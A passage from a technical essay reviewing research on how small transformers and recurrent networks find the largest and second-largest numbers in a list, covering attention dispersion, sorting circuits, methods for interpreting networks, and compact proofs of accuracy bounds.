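If $\delta$ stays fixed, every weight falls towards zero as $n$ grows. Their theorem extends this to whole transformers with a finite vocabulary, which bounds the starting vectors. Feedforward layers are continuous and attention only takes weighted averages, so the vectors in every layer, and therefore the scores, stay within fixed bounds however long the list is.

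These limits can matter at ordinary sequence lengths. On about 4,000 tokens of code, Veličković and colleagues measured an average $\delta$ of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In a head with that spread, no token can get more than about 7% of the attention. But some heads had a $\delta$ as high as 14.78, and for them the limit has no effect at this length.

A network can answer correctly even when each attention weight is small. Suppose a max-of-four network could read a random list of 6,400 numbers with its usual steps. The list would contain about a hundred copies of 63. Each would get only 0.7% of the attention, but together they would get about 71%, so the network would answer correctly. For this network, the weight of a single token matters less than the number of close competitors, as the list with four 49s showed.

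Close competitors are much more common among real-valued numbers, because the gaps between the numbers shrink as the list grows. If $n$ numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the score rises by $\beta$ over that range, neighbouring scores differ by about $\beta/n$. Once $n$ is much larger than $\beta$, the competitors together have about $n/\beta$ times the weight of the maximum. With $\beta=100$, the maximum would get more than 99% of the attention among 16 numbers, 9% among 1,024 and less than 1% among 16,384.

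Veličković and colleagues observed this kind of decline in a max-retrieval experiment. They trained a network with a single attention head to report a feature of the highest-valued item in sets of up to 16 items. They then tested it on larger sets with values drawn from the same distribution. Its average accuracy over ten training runs fell from 98.6% on 16 items to 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384.

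The random seed can also affect which inputs a network handles poorly. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to find the minimum of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 4,096. Some trained networks used both attention layers, and others worked equally well without the second. All were highly accurate on lists of 16. On longer lists, the networks that used both layers did worse, because they struggled when many numbers were close to the minimum. The networks that used one layer handled such lists better but struggled more with duplicates. Short lists rarely have many numbers close to the minimum, but long lists often do, so high accuracy on lists of 16 did not show which networks would work on longer ones.

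### Attempts to keep attention sharp

One remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor above 1, which is called lowering the temperature. Veličković and colleagues set this factor based on how spread out the attention was, without retraining the network. On 4,096 items, accuracy rose only from 22.6% to 24.9%. They did not lower the temperature to zero, because the head would then attend only to the highest-scoring item, which isn't always the right one.

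Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed multiplying attention scores by a factor that grows with the input length $n$. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tables of data, summarises this factor as $s\log n$, where $s$ is a learned number. An item whose original score trails the top one by $\Delta$ then gets $e^{-s\Delta\log n}=n^{-s\Delta}$ times the top item's weight. If all the competitors trail by at least $\Delta$, their combined weight is at most $n^{1-s\Delta}$ times the top item's. This bound shrinks as the list grows if $s\Delta>1$.

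Some evidence supports logarithmic scaling in language models. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compared three settings on a test where a model must find one fact in a long text. A factor that grew logarithmically with position worked best, a constant factor of 1.5 helped somewhat, and the model without scaling did worst on long texts. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived $\log n$ as the critical scale in a simplified model. Less scaling makes all tokens collapse onto one direction, and more scaling stops each token from receiving information from the others.

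But $\log n$ is not right for every distribution of scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, proved that the critical scale depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. In the example with evenly spread numbers, the scale would have to grow in proportion to $n$, much faster than $\log n$, because the competitors' relative weight depends on $n/\beta$.

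Another approach replaces softmax with a function that can give an item exactly zero weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, studied a family of such functions called α-entmax. For $\alpha=2$, the weights are

$$\alpha_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(s_i-\tau)$$

where the threshold $\tau$ makes them add up to 1. If the top score leads by at least 1, the top item gets all the attention. The max-of-four network's step of 1.236 would therefore be enough for a single 50 to beat any number of 49s. The remaining difficulty is that thousands of real numbers can have scores much closer together than 1. The best version by Vasylenko and colleagues, which also learns how to scale its scores with length, reached 62.7% on max retrieval with 4,096 items.

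*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports a much better result with a layer that compares items in pairs. For each item, the layer counts how many others outrank it, and it selects the item with a count of zero. After training on sets of up to 16 items, it selected the correct item in at least 99.95% of sets at every tested size up to 16,384, for all ten seeds.

In one of Mohsenvand's experiments, a network that used the same comparisons but trained with a soft count fell to 42% accuracy on 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand replaced the soft count with an exact one without changing the weights, accuracy rose to at least 99.96%, so the network had learned the right comparisons and only the soft counting had failed. Ordinary softmax networks also learned scores that were off by a few thousandths of the range of values, which made no visible difference among 16 items but often changed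 the winner among thousands.

The exact method takes a lot of computation because the general layer keeps a state for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items. The result also comes from a single new preprint, but it is strong evidence that the failure on long lists comes from how ordinary attention compares and combines scores rather than from the task.

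Some declines with length have a different cause. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) studied small attention networks that had to compare a letter with the one $N$ places earlier. Their performance fell as $N$ grew. Scalable softmax did not reduce this decline, and sharpening the attention of trained networks lowered their performance for $N$ from 1 to 5, because the networks used the attention weight on other positions in their calculation.

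### Excluding the largest number

An attention head whose score rises with a number's size gives the most weight to the largest number at any temperature. To find the second-largest, a transformer needs some way to exclude the largest.

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, proved a result about a single softmax head that has to retrieve the item with the $k$-th highest score, for $k\ge2$. In a sequence of $n$ items, with a head of dimension $d$ and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the feedforward layers need at least on the order of

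$$\varepsilon^{\,1-\frac{n-k-1}{d+1}}$$

parameters. For the second-highest of 100 scores and a head of dimension 6, halving the permitted error multiplies this minimum by about 7,400. For ten items and the 32 dimensions of the max-of-four network, the exponent is positive and the formula sets no useful minimum. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle for long lists and narrow heads, but it doesn't rule out a one-head solution for the ten-number task.

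Yu and colleagues also tested how much information trained two-layer networks retained about individual items. Training greatly increased the information retained about the highest-scoring item, but not about the second-highest. However, these networks were not trained to find the second-largest number, so their task did not particularly require that information.

A straightforward solution is to add a second attention layer that repeats the first layer's search for the maximum, with a penalty on the number the first layer found. The penalty has to outweigh the gap between the two largest numbers. With a step of 1.236 and a penalty of 10, the second layer would correctly choose 49 from the list 50, 49, 10, 3. From the list 50, 10, 3, 1, it would choose 50 again, because the 40 steps between 50 and 10 add up to about 49 points. To work for every list of numbers from 0 to 63, the penalty would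 have to exceed 63 steps, or about 78 points.

Transformers that sort lists learn to exclude numbers they have already output. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained networks with one attention layer and no feedforward layers on lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The network reads the unsorted list and a separator, then outputs the numbers in increasing order. Each number it outputs is added to the end of the sequence and supplies the query for the next step. The heads attend most to the smallest number larger than the one just output. After the network outputs 10, for example, 12 gets a higher attention score than 15, while 10 and everything below it get low scores.

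The attention scores in the max-of-four network are almost independent of the query, whereas the query in the sorting network excludes numbers already in the output. A network that sorted in decreasing order could find the second-largest number in the same way, but only after it had output the largest and received it back as input. A network that has to give the second argmax immediately would need to find the largest number and exclude it internally.

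Urdshals and Urdshals found that two heads usually split the range of numbers between them. Both attend to larger numbers, but each copies only the numbers in its own ranges. These ranges overlap early in training and separate later. The split also appeared in networks trained without weight decay.

In the standard training lists, neighbouring numbers in sorted order differ by about 4.7 on average. Networks trained on lists with more closely spaced numbers learned scores that fell more steeply from one number to the next. The product of this slope and the average spacing was nearly constant, so the networks seem to have separated the scores of typical neighbours by about the same amount in each case. This is consistent with the step in the max-of-four network, which is hardly larger than its training lists require.

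When the average spacing was only 2.2, the two heads learned a different arrangement. One head copied all the numbers, and the other attended to similar numbers but lowered their logits, which Urdshals and Urdshals call copy suppression. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly. The head made the network a little more confident in its answers but was not needed for sorting.

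Copy suppression could in principle help find the second-largest number with only one layer. Suppose one head copies with a step of 1.236 and another suppresses with twice that step. For the list 50, 49, 10, 3, the first head puts 77% of its attention on 50 and 23% on 49, while the second puts 92% on 50 and 8% on 49. Subtracting the second head's output from the first head's leaves −15% for 50 and +15% for 49, so 49 has the largest weight. But for 50, 10, 3, 1, both heads put almost all their attention on 50, so subtraction leaves almost nothing. With much smaller steps, the third or fourth number could have the largest weight instead. This scheme might work as part of a network, but it isn't a complete algorithm.

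Gatmiry and colleagues found another use for a second layer in networks that sort 16 different numbers. In some of these networks, the first attention layer provides an upper limit for the next number, and the second focuses on the range between the current number and that limit. To test this, they forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, and the second layer's top-ranked number then usually fell between the current number and the chosen one. This pattern did not hold for very small gaps, where the first layer often found the next number on its own.

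The networks that used both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly, while those that relied on one layer failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers. The opposite happened with minimum-finding. Small changes to the initial weights determined whether a network used one layer or both. When both layers started at the same scale, 26% of networks used both. Increasing the second layer's initial scale by 30% raised this to 100%, and increasing the first layer's by 20% reduced it to zero.

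Nobody appears to have published an analysis of a transformer trained on the second argmax. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series of small networks to reverse-engineer, includes one- and two-layer transformers that find the maximum of a list, but none that find the second-largest number. It is therefore unknown whether a trained transformer would penalise the maximum in a second layer, subtract one head from another or do something else. Transformers may also be hard to train on this task. Veličković and colleagues cite earlier work by Ong and Veličković as a sign that finding the second minimum can be difficult to learn, even on sequences of the length used in training.

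### Comparing two years in GPT-2

A pretrained language model can compare numbers without using attention for the comparison. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 sentences about a war that lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17–, leaving the model to supply the last two digits. They found that the model's final feedforward layers raise the probability of years after 32. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisited the task with a second network, trained to reproduce the feedforward layers with features that are easier to interpret. It found features that favour larger years, but some of them hardly depended on the starting year. One could favour 62 even when the war started in 1790. Goodfire selected the features using a single sentence with the starting year 1711, which may explain why some of them worked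 like a fixed threshold near that year. The task is also simpler than finding a maximum, because the model only has to favour any later year, not choose the largest number from a list.

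## Which methods recover the algorithm, and when several explanations fit

ARC and its readers used several methods to study the second-argmax networks. Another option, common in other work, is to exchange activations between inputs. Each method uses different information and has a different weakness on ranking tasks.

| Method | What it takes in | What it yields | Where it fails on ranking tasks |
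|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Weights only | Formulas for single neurons | Neurons with many strong connections |
| Simplifying the inputs | Runs on chosen sequences | A clearer view of one part of the behaviour | Leaves out the interference behind most errors |
| Fitting activations | Recorded states and a guess at useful quantities | An approximate formula | Doesn't show that the network uses those quantities |
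| Ablation | Runs with a part removed | Which parts matter | Nearly every neuron matters |
| Exchanging activations | Runs on pairs of inputs | A test of what a part carries | Several neurons depend on the same quantity |
| Fixing the activation pattern | Weights and one pattern | A single matrix | Far too many patterns |

Reading the weights is the only method here that can give a result for all inputs, as it did with two numbers. Fixing the activation pattern, as Keane did for sequences with two nonzero numbers, is just as exact, but only for inputs that share the pattern. In a ranking network, however, the pattern contains the comparisons. For example, neuron 4's on-or-off state shows whether the newest number is a new maximum. An analysis that takes the pattern as given doesn't explain how the network made those comparisons.

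### Why a good fit is not enough

One reader's formula closely fits the inputs that four neurons of the 432-parameter network receive from the previous hidden state. The fit shows that the running maximum, the second-largest number so far and the age of the maximum nearly determine these inputs, but not that the rest of the network uses those quantities.

In the handcrafted network for two numbers, the hidden state encodes the distance $|x_1-x_0|$, but the distance has no effect on the answer. The final state is $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1))$, so its two neurons always add up to the distance, and regressing the distance on the state gives an $R^2$ of exactly 1. But the readout depends only on the difference between the neurons. On the input (0.5, 1.2), the state is (0.7, 0). Replacing it with (1.7, 1) raises the sum from 0.7 to 2.7 but leaves the logits at 0.7 and −0.7.

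The largest and second-largest of ten Gaussian numbers have a correlation of about 0.63, so a neuron that tracks one will also partly track the other. This makes it harder to tell which of the two the neuron represents.

Researchers often test for a quantity by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts the quantity from a network's activations. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) note that a successful probe need not imply any causal link between the quantity and the network's output. They also warn that the probe itself may have learned to compute the quantity. This could easily happen in a ranking task. If a network stored ten numbers but never compared them, a probe with enough ReLU layers could still output their maximum by comparing them itself.

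### Removing and exchanging activations

Causal methods involve changing an activation and observing the result. The simplest is ablation. After the 432-parameter network has read 0.5, 1.2 and −0.3, ARC's approximate formulas give 1.2 for neuron 2 and zero for neuron 4. If we set neuron 2 to zero and the next number is 0.9, neuron 4 becomes 0.9, as if 0.9 were a new maximum. The network would probably make more mistakes, which would show that neuron 2 matters but not what it holds, because accuracy could fall just as much if it held something else. Ablation also doesn't much narrow down which neurons to study, since Keane found that almost every ablation hurts this network badly.

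Exchanging activations is more informative because it gives a specific prediction. Suppose we replace neuron 2's value with the one it has in another sequence, whose running maximum is 0.6. If neuron 2 holds the running maximum, then neuron 4 should become 0.3 when 0.9 arrives. If neuron 2 instead held, say, the sum of the positive numbers, we would usually expect a different value.

The exchange is harder to interpret for the later neurons. Neuron 7 still holds 1.5, the difference between the old maximum of 1.2 and the last number, −0.3. Neuron 1 recovers the last number by subtracting neuron 7 from the maximum, so with the new maximum it would get 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9 instead of −0.3. The edited state mixes two sequences, and there might be no real sequence that produces it. A clean test would have to exchange every neuron that depends on the maximum, but for 11 of the 16 neurons, nobody knows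 whether they do.

### MIPS, from recurrent networks to Python code

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole process for small recurrent networks. Its method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), turns examples of a task into a Python program in four steps.

1. **Training.** MIPS looks for the smallest recurrent network that solves the task with 100% accuracy on a test batch of 65,536 samples. It tries five random seeds for each size.
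2. **Simplification.** It rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates that leave the network's behaviour the same but make the weights simpler. This has the same purpose as rescaling neurons in the second-argmax networks. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **State table.** It records the hidden states and tries to label each one with a few bits or whole numbers. A table then gives the next state for every combination of state and input.
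4. **Formulas.** It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

Simplification can decide whether the resulting program is readable. For the task of adding up the last five numbers, MIPS without simplification produced a correct program with starting values such as 198 and 483 and five variables that all depended on each other. With simplification, the program stores the last five numbers, moves each one along when a new number arrives, and adds them.

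The labelling in the third step depends on regular spacing. If a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can write the values as $0.2+1.5k$ and replace them with the whole numbers $k=1,2,4,5$. For bits, it looks for $2^b$ clusters and tries every way of assigning them to strings of $b$ bits. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

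MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples of the same tasks, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, including the addition of two binary numbers, for which its program keeps track of the carried bit as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so in the 30 tasks MIPS failed, it failed to extract a program from a network that had learned the task.

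Two of the tasks are to find the minimum or maximum of the integers seen so far. MIPS solved neither, while GPT-4 Turbo solved both. No task requires finding the position of the maximum or the second-largest number. Three tasks come closest to an argmax because they require finding the integer that has occurred most often, which is the argmax of a list of counts. MIPS failed on those too, because the networks stored information in continuous variables instead of a finite set of states.

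Michaud and colleagues don't explain the failures on the minimum and maximum. One possible obstacle is that the formula search stops at six symbols, while the standard formula $\max(a,b)=(a+b+|a-b|)/2$ needs eight in their notation even before the division by two. Division also isn't among the listed operations. The hidden states may also have been too irregular to label, as happened on another task with absolute values.

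Real-valued inputs would be harder still. When inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, the running maximum has finitely many possible values, but Gaussian numbers almost never repeat and their gaps have no common divisor. Nearly every sequence leads to new hidden states, so there are no clusters to label and no finite table of states. Rounding the inputs would help only partly, because the number of states could still be large. Even with 64 possible values and ten positions, the one-pass program for the second argmax has up to about 190,000 combinations of its four stored items. Michaud and colleagues list floating-point variables as a future extension.

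MIPS trains its own networks and keeps only those that solve the task perfectly, so a program that solves the task also describes their behaviour. But the 432-parameter network gets some sequences wrong, and a correct program would misdescribe it on those sequences.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is also meant to be automatic, but it splits the weights into parts instead of producing a program. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with three requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible.

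Their method needed a lot of computing resources because every part was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced this need by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece computes one weighted sum of the incoming values and adds multiples of it to the receiving neurons. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict how important each piece is. During training, the method shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random amounts with ones chosen to change the output as much as possible, and decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

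No one appears to have published a decomposition of a recurrent network or of a network that ranks numbers. The 2025 tests of the rank-one method used toy feedforward models with known mechanisms, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) covers transformers. The 2026 paper describes the approach as readily applicable to any architecture, so this gap should be easy to fill.

The 432-parameter network would be a good test because part of the answer is already available. If we round its weights as ARC did, three rank-one pieces reproduce all 11 strong recurrent weights into the five explained neurons:

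| Weighted sum | Neurons that receive it |
|---|---|
| Neuron 2 + neuron 4, the running maximum | 1, 2 and 7, and 4 with a minus sign |
| Neuron 2, the maximum one step earlier | 6 |
| Neuron 6 − neuron 7 | 1 |

The method might still not find these pieces, because the same weights are also the sum of other sets of three rank-one pieces. It selects one set over another mainly when some inputs don't need every piece, but the network needs the running maximum at almost every step. Only the last piece is often idle, because neurons 6 and 7 are equal unless the largest number came just before the newest one. Anyone who tries this will also have to decide whether to let a piece be off at one step of a sequence and on at the next.

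### Equal accuracy, different circuits

Networks with the same accuracy may have different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 gated recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of bits had contained an odd number of ones so far (its parity). All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

He and colleagues then looked for the units that carry the parity, using an exchange of activations:

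1. The network reads three bits, the base, and separately three other bits, the donor.
2. A chosen set of hidden units takes its values from the donor run, and the other units keep theirs from the base run.
3. The network continues from this mixed state and reads three more bits.
4. The exchange succeeds if the output is the parity of the donor bits followed by the last three.

If the base is 101, the donor is 100 and the final bits are 010, the base has an even number of ones and the donor has an odd number. The final bits add one more. The network would normally output "odd", but it should output "even" if the exchanged units encode the parity.

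He and colleagues computed the success rate of every set of units over all $8^3=512$ combinations of base, donor and final bits. They defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set with a success rate above a threshold. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

The threshold is a little less demanding than it looks. In half of the combinations, base and donor have the same parity, so an exchange should succeed even if it transfers nothing. A set can therefore pass with a success rate of just over 80% on the combinations where the parities differ.

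A sharp threshold can also exaggerate differences. If the best pair of units succeeds 91% of the time in one network and 89% in another, the first may have a circuit size of two and the second at least three, although the networks may be very similar. He and colleagues observed such a jump during training, when one network's circuit size fell from four to three between two checkpoints without any loss of accuracy. Their result is good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine how many units carry the parity. It is weaker evidence that the networks compute parity by different procedures, because the test only locates the parity, on the assumption that each network carries it.

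Their main theoretical result is a minimum number of trials for confirming such a claim. They prove that an experiment with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ that is sure to confirm a true claim needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average, where $D^*$ is the information per trial that separates the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. For example, suppose the claim is that some pair of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and $\alpha=5\%$. The minimum is about 180 trials if the best pair succeeds 95% of the time, and about 5,200 if it succeeds 91% of the time.

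Relying on a small sample is risky for the same reason. He et al. ran the test on attention heads in six language models with the GPT-2 architecture. When the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, some set still scored above it 38% of the time with a sample of 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

Behaviour alone may not show which algorithm a network uses, however many trials are run. For example, a recurrent network and a feedforward chain built by He and colleagues have identical input-output statistics at a given delay, so no experiment limited to those inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

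### Several explanations of one network

A single network can also contain several circuits that pass the same test. Suppose three units each hold a copy of the parity and the output follows the majority. Exchanging any two of them changes the answer, so there are three smallest circuits and no reason to prefer one. Similarly, at one point between two training checkpoints of a parity network, three candidate sets passed the threshold at once. But in each of the five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, exactly one pair of heads passed.

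Different explanations can be compatible. For neuron 6 of the 432-parameter network, ARC's leave-one-out maximum and a formula in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers can describe exactly the same function, so choosing between them is a matter of convenience. Explanations conflict when they involve different intermediate steps.

He and colleagues cite earlier warnings that more than one explanation may fit the evidence, and that tests comparing a network with a simpler algorithm can be too permissive. Two rival algorithms for the second argmax illustrate the second warning. One keeps track of a leader and a runner-up, and the other sorts the list and takes the second entry. To test either by exchanging activations, a researcher needs a way to translate hidden states into the algorithm's variables and back. The researcher translates a state, changes one variable, translates the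 result back and lets the network finish.

If the translation can be any function, both algorithms may pass. On a finite set of test sequences, almost every sequence leaves a different hidden state, so the translation can act as a lookup table that identifies the sequence and then calculates whatever variables the algorithm needs. To translate back, it can pick any hidden state from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires. The test succeeds, but the translation has computed the variables itself, and the same method would make almost any other correct algorithm fit.

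The usual remedy is to restrict the translation, for example to weighted sums of neurons. A weighted sum can't compare two numbers, so if neurons 2 and 4 add up to the running maximum, the network must have done the comparing. But a restriction can also exclude the right answer. If Keane's analysis is correct, the 432-parameter network records position as an angle, and no weighted sum of neurons equals an angle. The small gated networks that store symbols at different scales would pose the same problem.

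The translation must therefore be flexible enough to fit the network's encoding, but not so flexible that it could solve the task by itself. A useful check is to apply the same kind of translation to an untrained network of the same size. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, the fit is little evidence of what training produced.

### Axioms for an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues instead wrote down axioms that an explanation must satisfy. They applied them to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause has two options, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$". The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to their explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses and the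 second checks the possible assignments, of which there are at most 32.

An explanation in their sense is a program with the same number of steps as the network, together with translations between the network's activations and the program's variables. Each of the following must hold at every step for at least a proportion $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs:

- **Prefix equivalence:** if the program runs from the beginning, its variables match the network's translated activations.
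- **Component equivalence:** if the program takes over the network's actual activations from just before the step and runs only that step, the results match.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the program replaces all the network's steps up to that point, the network's final output stays the same.
- **Component replaceability:** if the program replaces only that one step, the final output stays the same.

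The prefix tests matter most for recurrent networks because they detect errors that build up. If neuron 2 lost 2% of the running maximum at every step, as in the earlier example, an analyst who allows errors of 5% would accept each step on its own, but the explanation would fail the prefix test once the losses had added up. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a modular addition network gave evidence for individual components but not for prefixes. ARC's explanation of the five neurons has the same gap because ARC didn't track its approximation errors.

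An analyst can check the axioms on a sample of inputs and put a confidence interval on $\varepsilon$. For ranking networks, the analyst would first have to choose a tolerance, because the axioms require exact matches and a real-valued running maximum will never match exactly. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The analyst chooses the translations, so an overly powerful translation could still pass, and so could two different programs. A stricter option is to require that the explanation support a proof of the network's accuracy.

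### A transformer that had not learned its rule

Some networks may have no neat algorithm to find. Stephen Casper set a puzzle in which a one-layer transformer labels every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112 with a 0 or a 1. Solvers had to work out both the rule behind the training labels and the network's mechanism. The network agrees with the rule on 98.6% of the 12,769 pairs.

Two researchers first fixed the attention weights at their average values, much as one can fix the activation pattern of a recurrent network. The simplified network still labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly. In it, each of the two numbers adds its own contribution to an internal vector. The network outputs 1 roughly when this vector passes a threshold in each of two directions.

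They tested the explanation on the full network by replacing everything it treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. Accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 94.1%, which strongly supports the mechanism. But they found no trace of a formula behind the labels. They argued that the network had memorised the shapes of the two regions and filled in the gaps, so nobody could read the original rule from its weights.

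Casper accepted the solution with a reservation because the rule was still missing. He saw the case as a counterexample to the idea that neural networks generally discover the program behind their training data.

Researchers know the rule for the second argmax in advance, so they run the opposite risk of concluding that a network implements it when the network only approximates it. ARC's handcrafted model for ten numbers is right and the trained network is wrong on at least about 3.7% of all sequences, and an explanation of the trained network has to account for those errors too.

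## Proving a lower bound on accuracy

A good explanation of a network should shorten a proof about it. A proof has to cover every input, and someone who knows how the network works can cover many inputs with a single argument. Gross and colleagues tried this on their max-of-four transformer, which gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. They wanted to prove statements of the form "this network is right on at least 95% of all lists".

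Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a program with a theorem. The program reads a network's weights and outputs a number. The theorem states that, for every network with this architecture, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a trained network completes the proof. The theorem takes up far less space than a record of the computation, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

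The program can use a human explanation to decide what to compute, but it can't assume the explanation is correct, because the theorem has to hold for all possible weights. If the explanation is wrong, the bound will usually be low, but it will still be valid. A program that always outputs 0 also satisfies the theorem, so a proof is informative only if it gives a high bound. For comparison, a network that answered 63 for every list would be right 6.1% of the time.

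### Checking fewer lists

The brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4$ lists, about 16.8 million, and computes the exact accuracy without using any explanation of how the network works. The accuracy averages 99.92% over the 151 trained networks. The computation takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion, and each additional number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the list 50, 10, 3, 20 and a possible wrong answer, say 49. Each number in the list has an attention weight $w$ and changes the logit of 49 relative to the logit of 50 by some amount $v$. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the head's total effect on that difference is

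$$\frac{A+w_{10}v_{10}+w_3v_3}{B+w_{10}+w_3}$$

where $A$ and $B$ collect the contributions of 50 and 20. For the list 50, 10, 10, 20, the numerator is $A+2w_{10}v_{10}$ and the denominator is $B+2w_{10}$. The list 50, 3, 3, 20 gives the same expressions with 3 in place of 10. The mixed list's numerator is the average of the other two numerators, and its denominator is the average of the other two denominators, so its fraction lies between theirs. The direct path depends only on the last number, which is 20 in all three lists. If the network prefers 50 to 49 on both simpler lists, it therefore also does so on the mixed one.

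The program only has to check lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 combinations of these three, each with a few versions that differ in how many copies of the numbers they contain. For each version, the program assumes the order that most favours a wrong answer. The number of operations grows with the cube of the range of possible numbers, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

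The bound is lower than the true accuracy because a failure on one simple list stops the program from certifying many others. For example, the list 50, 49, 49, 49 is risky for this mechanism. If a network gets it wrong, the program can't certify 50, 10, 49, 49 either, even though 50 would typically get 63% of the attention there and beat 49 by a comfortable margin.

The cubic proof is most useful for longer lists. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and used the same strategy to prove, in under two minutes, average accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. Sampling gives a better estimate of the accuracy for 20 numbers, 99.5%, but can't guarantee it.

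### Using more of the mechanism

The cubic proof uses little of what the network has learned. To avoid checking every combination of three numbers, the program has to treat some numbers alike, which requires knowing more about the attention scores.

Since scores rise with size, the program can choose a gap $g$ and treat all numbers at least $g$ below the largest as one group. It assumes that each of them does as much damage as the worst member of the group. It gives up on lists that contain a number closer to the largest than $g$, except for copies of the largest itself, and counts them as wrong. The share of random lists that remains is about

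$$\left(\frac{65-g}{64}\right)^4$$

In 94% of lists, every number smaller than the largest is smaller by at least 2. The share falls to 72% for a gap of 6 and 67% for a gap of 7. The best of these proofs gives an average bound of 70.2%, about what we would expect if the program failed to verify every list with another number one to six below the largest. This is only a rough comparison, because the program uses different gaps for different cases. Still, it suggests that the bound is so far below the true accuracy because the network gets most lists with numbers close to the largest right, but the shorter proof can't show it.

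The program also has to add up effects that depend on different pairs of numbers. If it takes the worst case of each effect separately, it may combine cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the network adds 10 points to the right answer's lead when the largest number is 50 and 0 when it is 20, give or take 0.1 in each case. Another part adds −8 and +2 in the same two cases. The lead is never below 1.9, but adding the separate minimums, −0.1 and −8, gives −8.1.

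Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss with what they call the mean+diff trick, which moves the average of one part to the other before taking minimums. In the example, adding the averages 10 and 0 to −8 and +2 respectively gives 2 in both cases. Subtracting the remaining variation of 0.1 gives a bound of 1.9 again. Without the trick, the average bound on accuracy drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

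Finally, the program can replace the table of attention scores with its one dominant pattern and a limit on everything else. It can do much the same for the direct path. The main strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Operations | Average bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
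| Sub-cubic, one pattern for attention | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, one pattern each for attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% | $2^{13}$ |
| Quadratic treatment of attention | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |
| Quadratic treatment of attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | $2^{13}$ |

The last four strategies save almost no computation at this size, partly because they all still compute the full table for the OV circuit. Gross and colleagues know that the table copies numbers but not how the smaller matrices behind it produce the copying, so they found no way to check it with less computation.

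### The worst case for everything unexplained

A proof must assume that the parts of the network an explanation leaves out take whatever values would lower accuracy most, because otherwise the bound might be false for some inputs. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation instead sets those parts to zero or to typical values.

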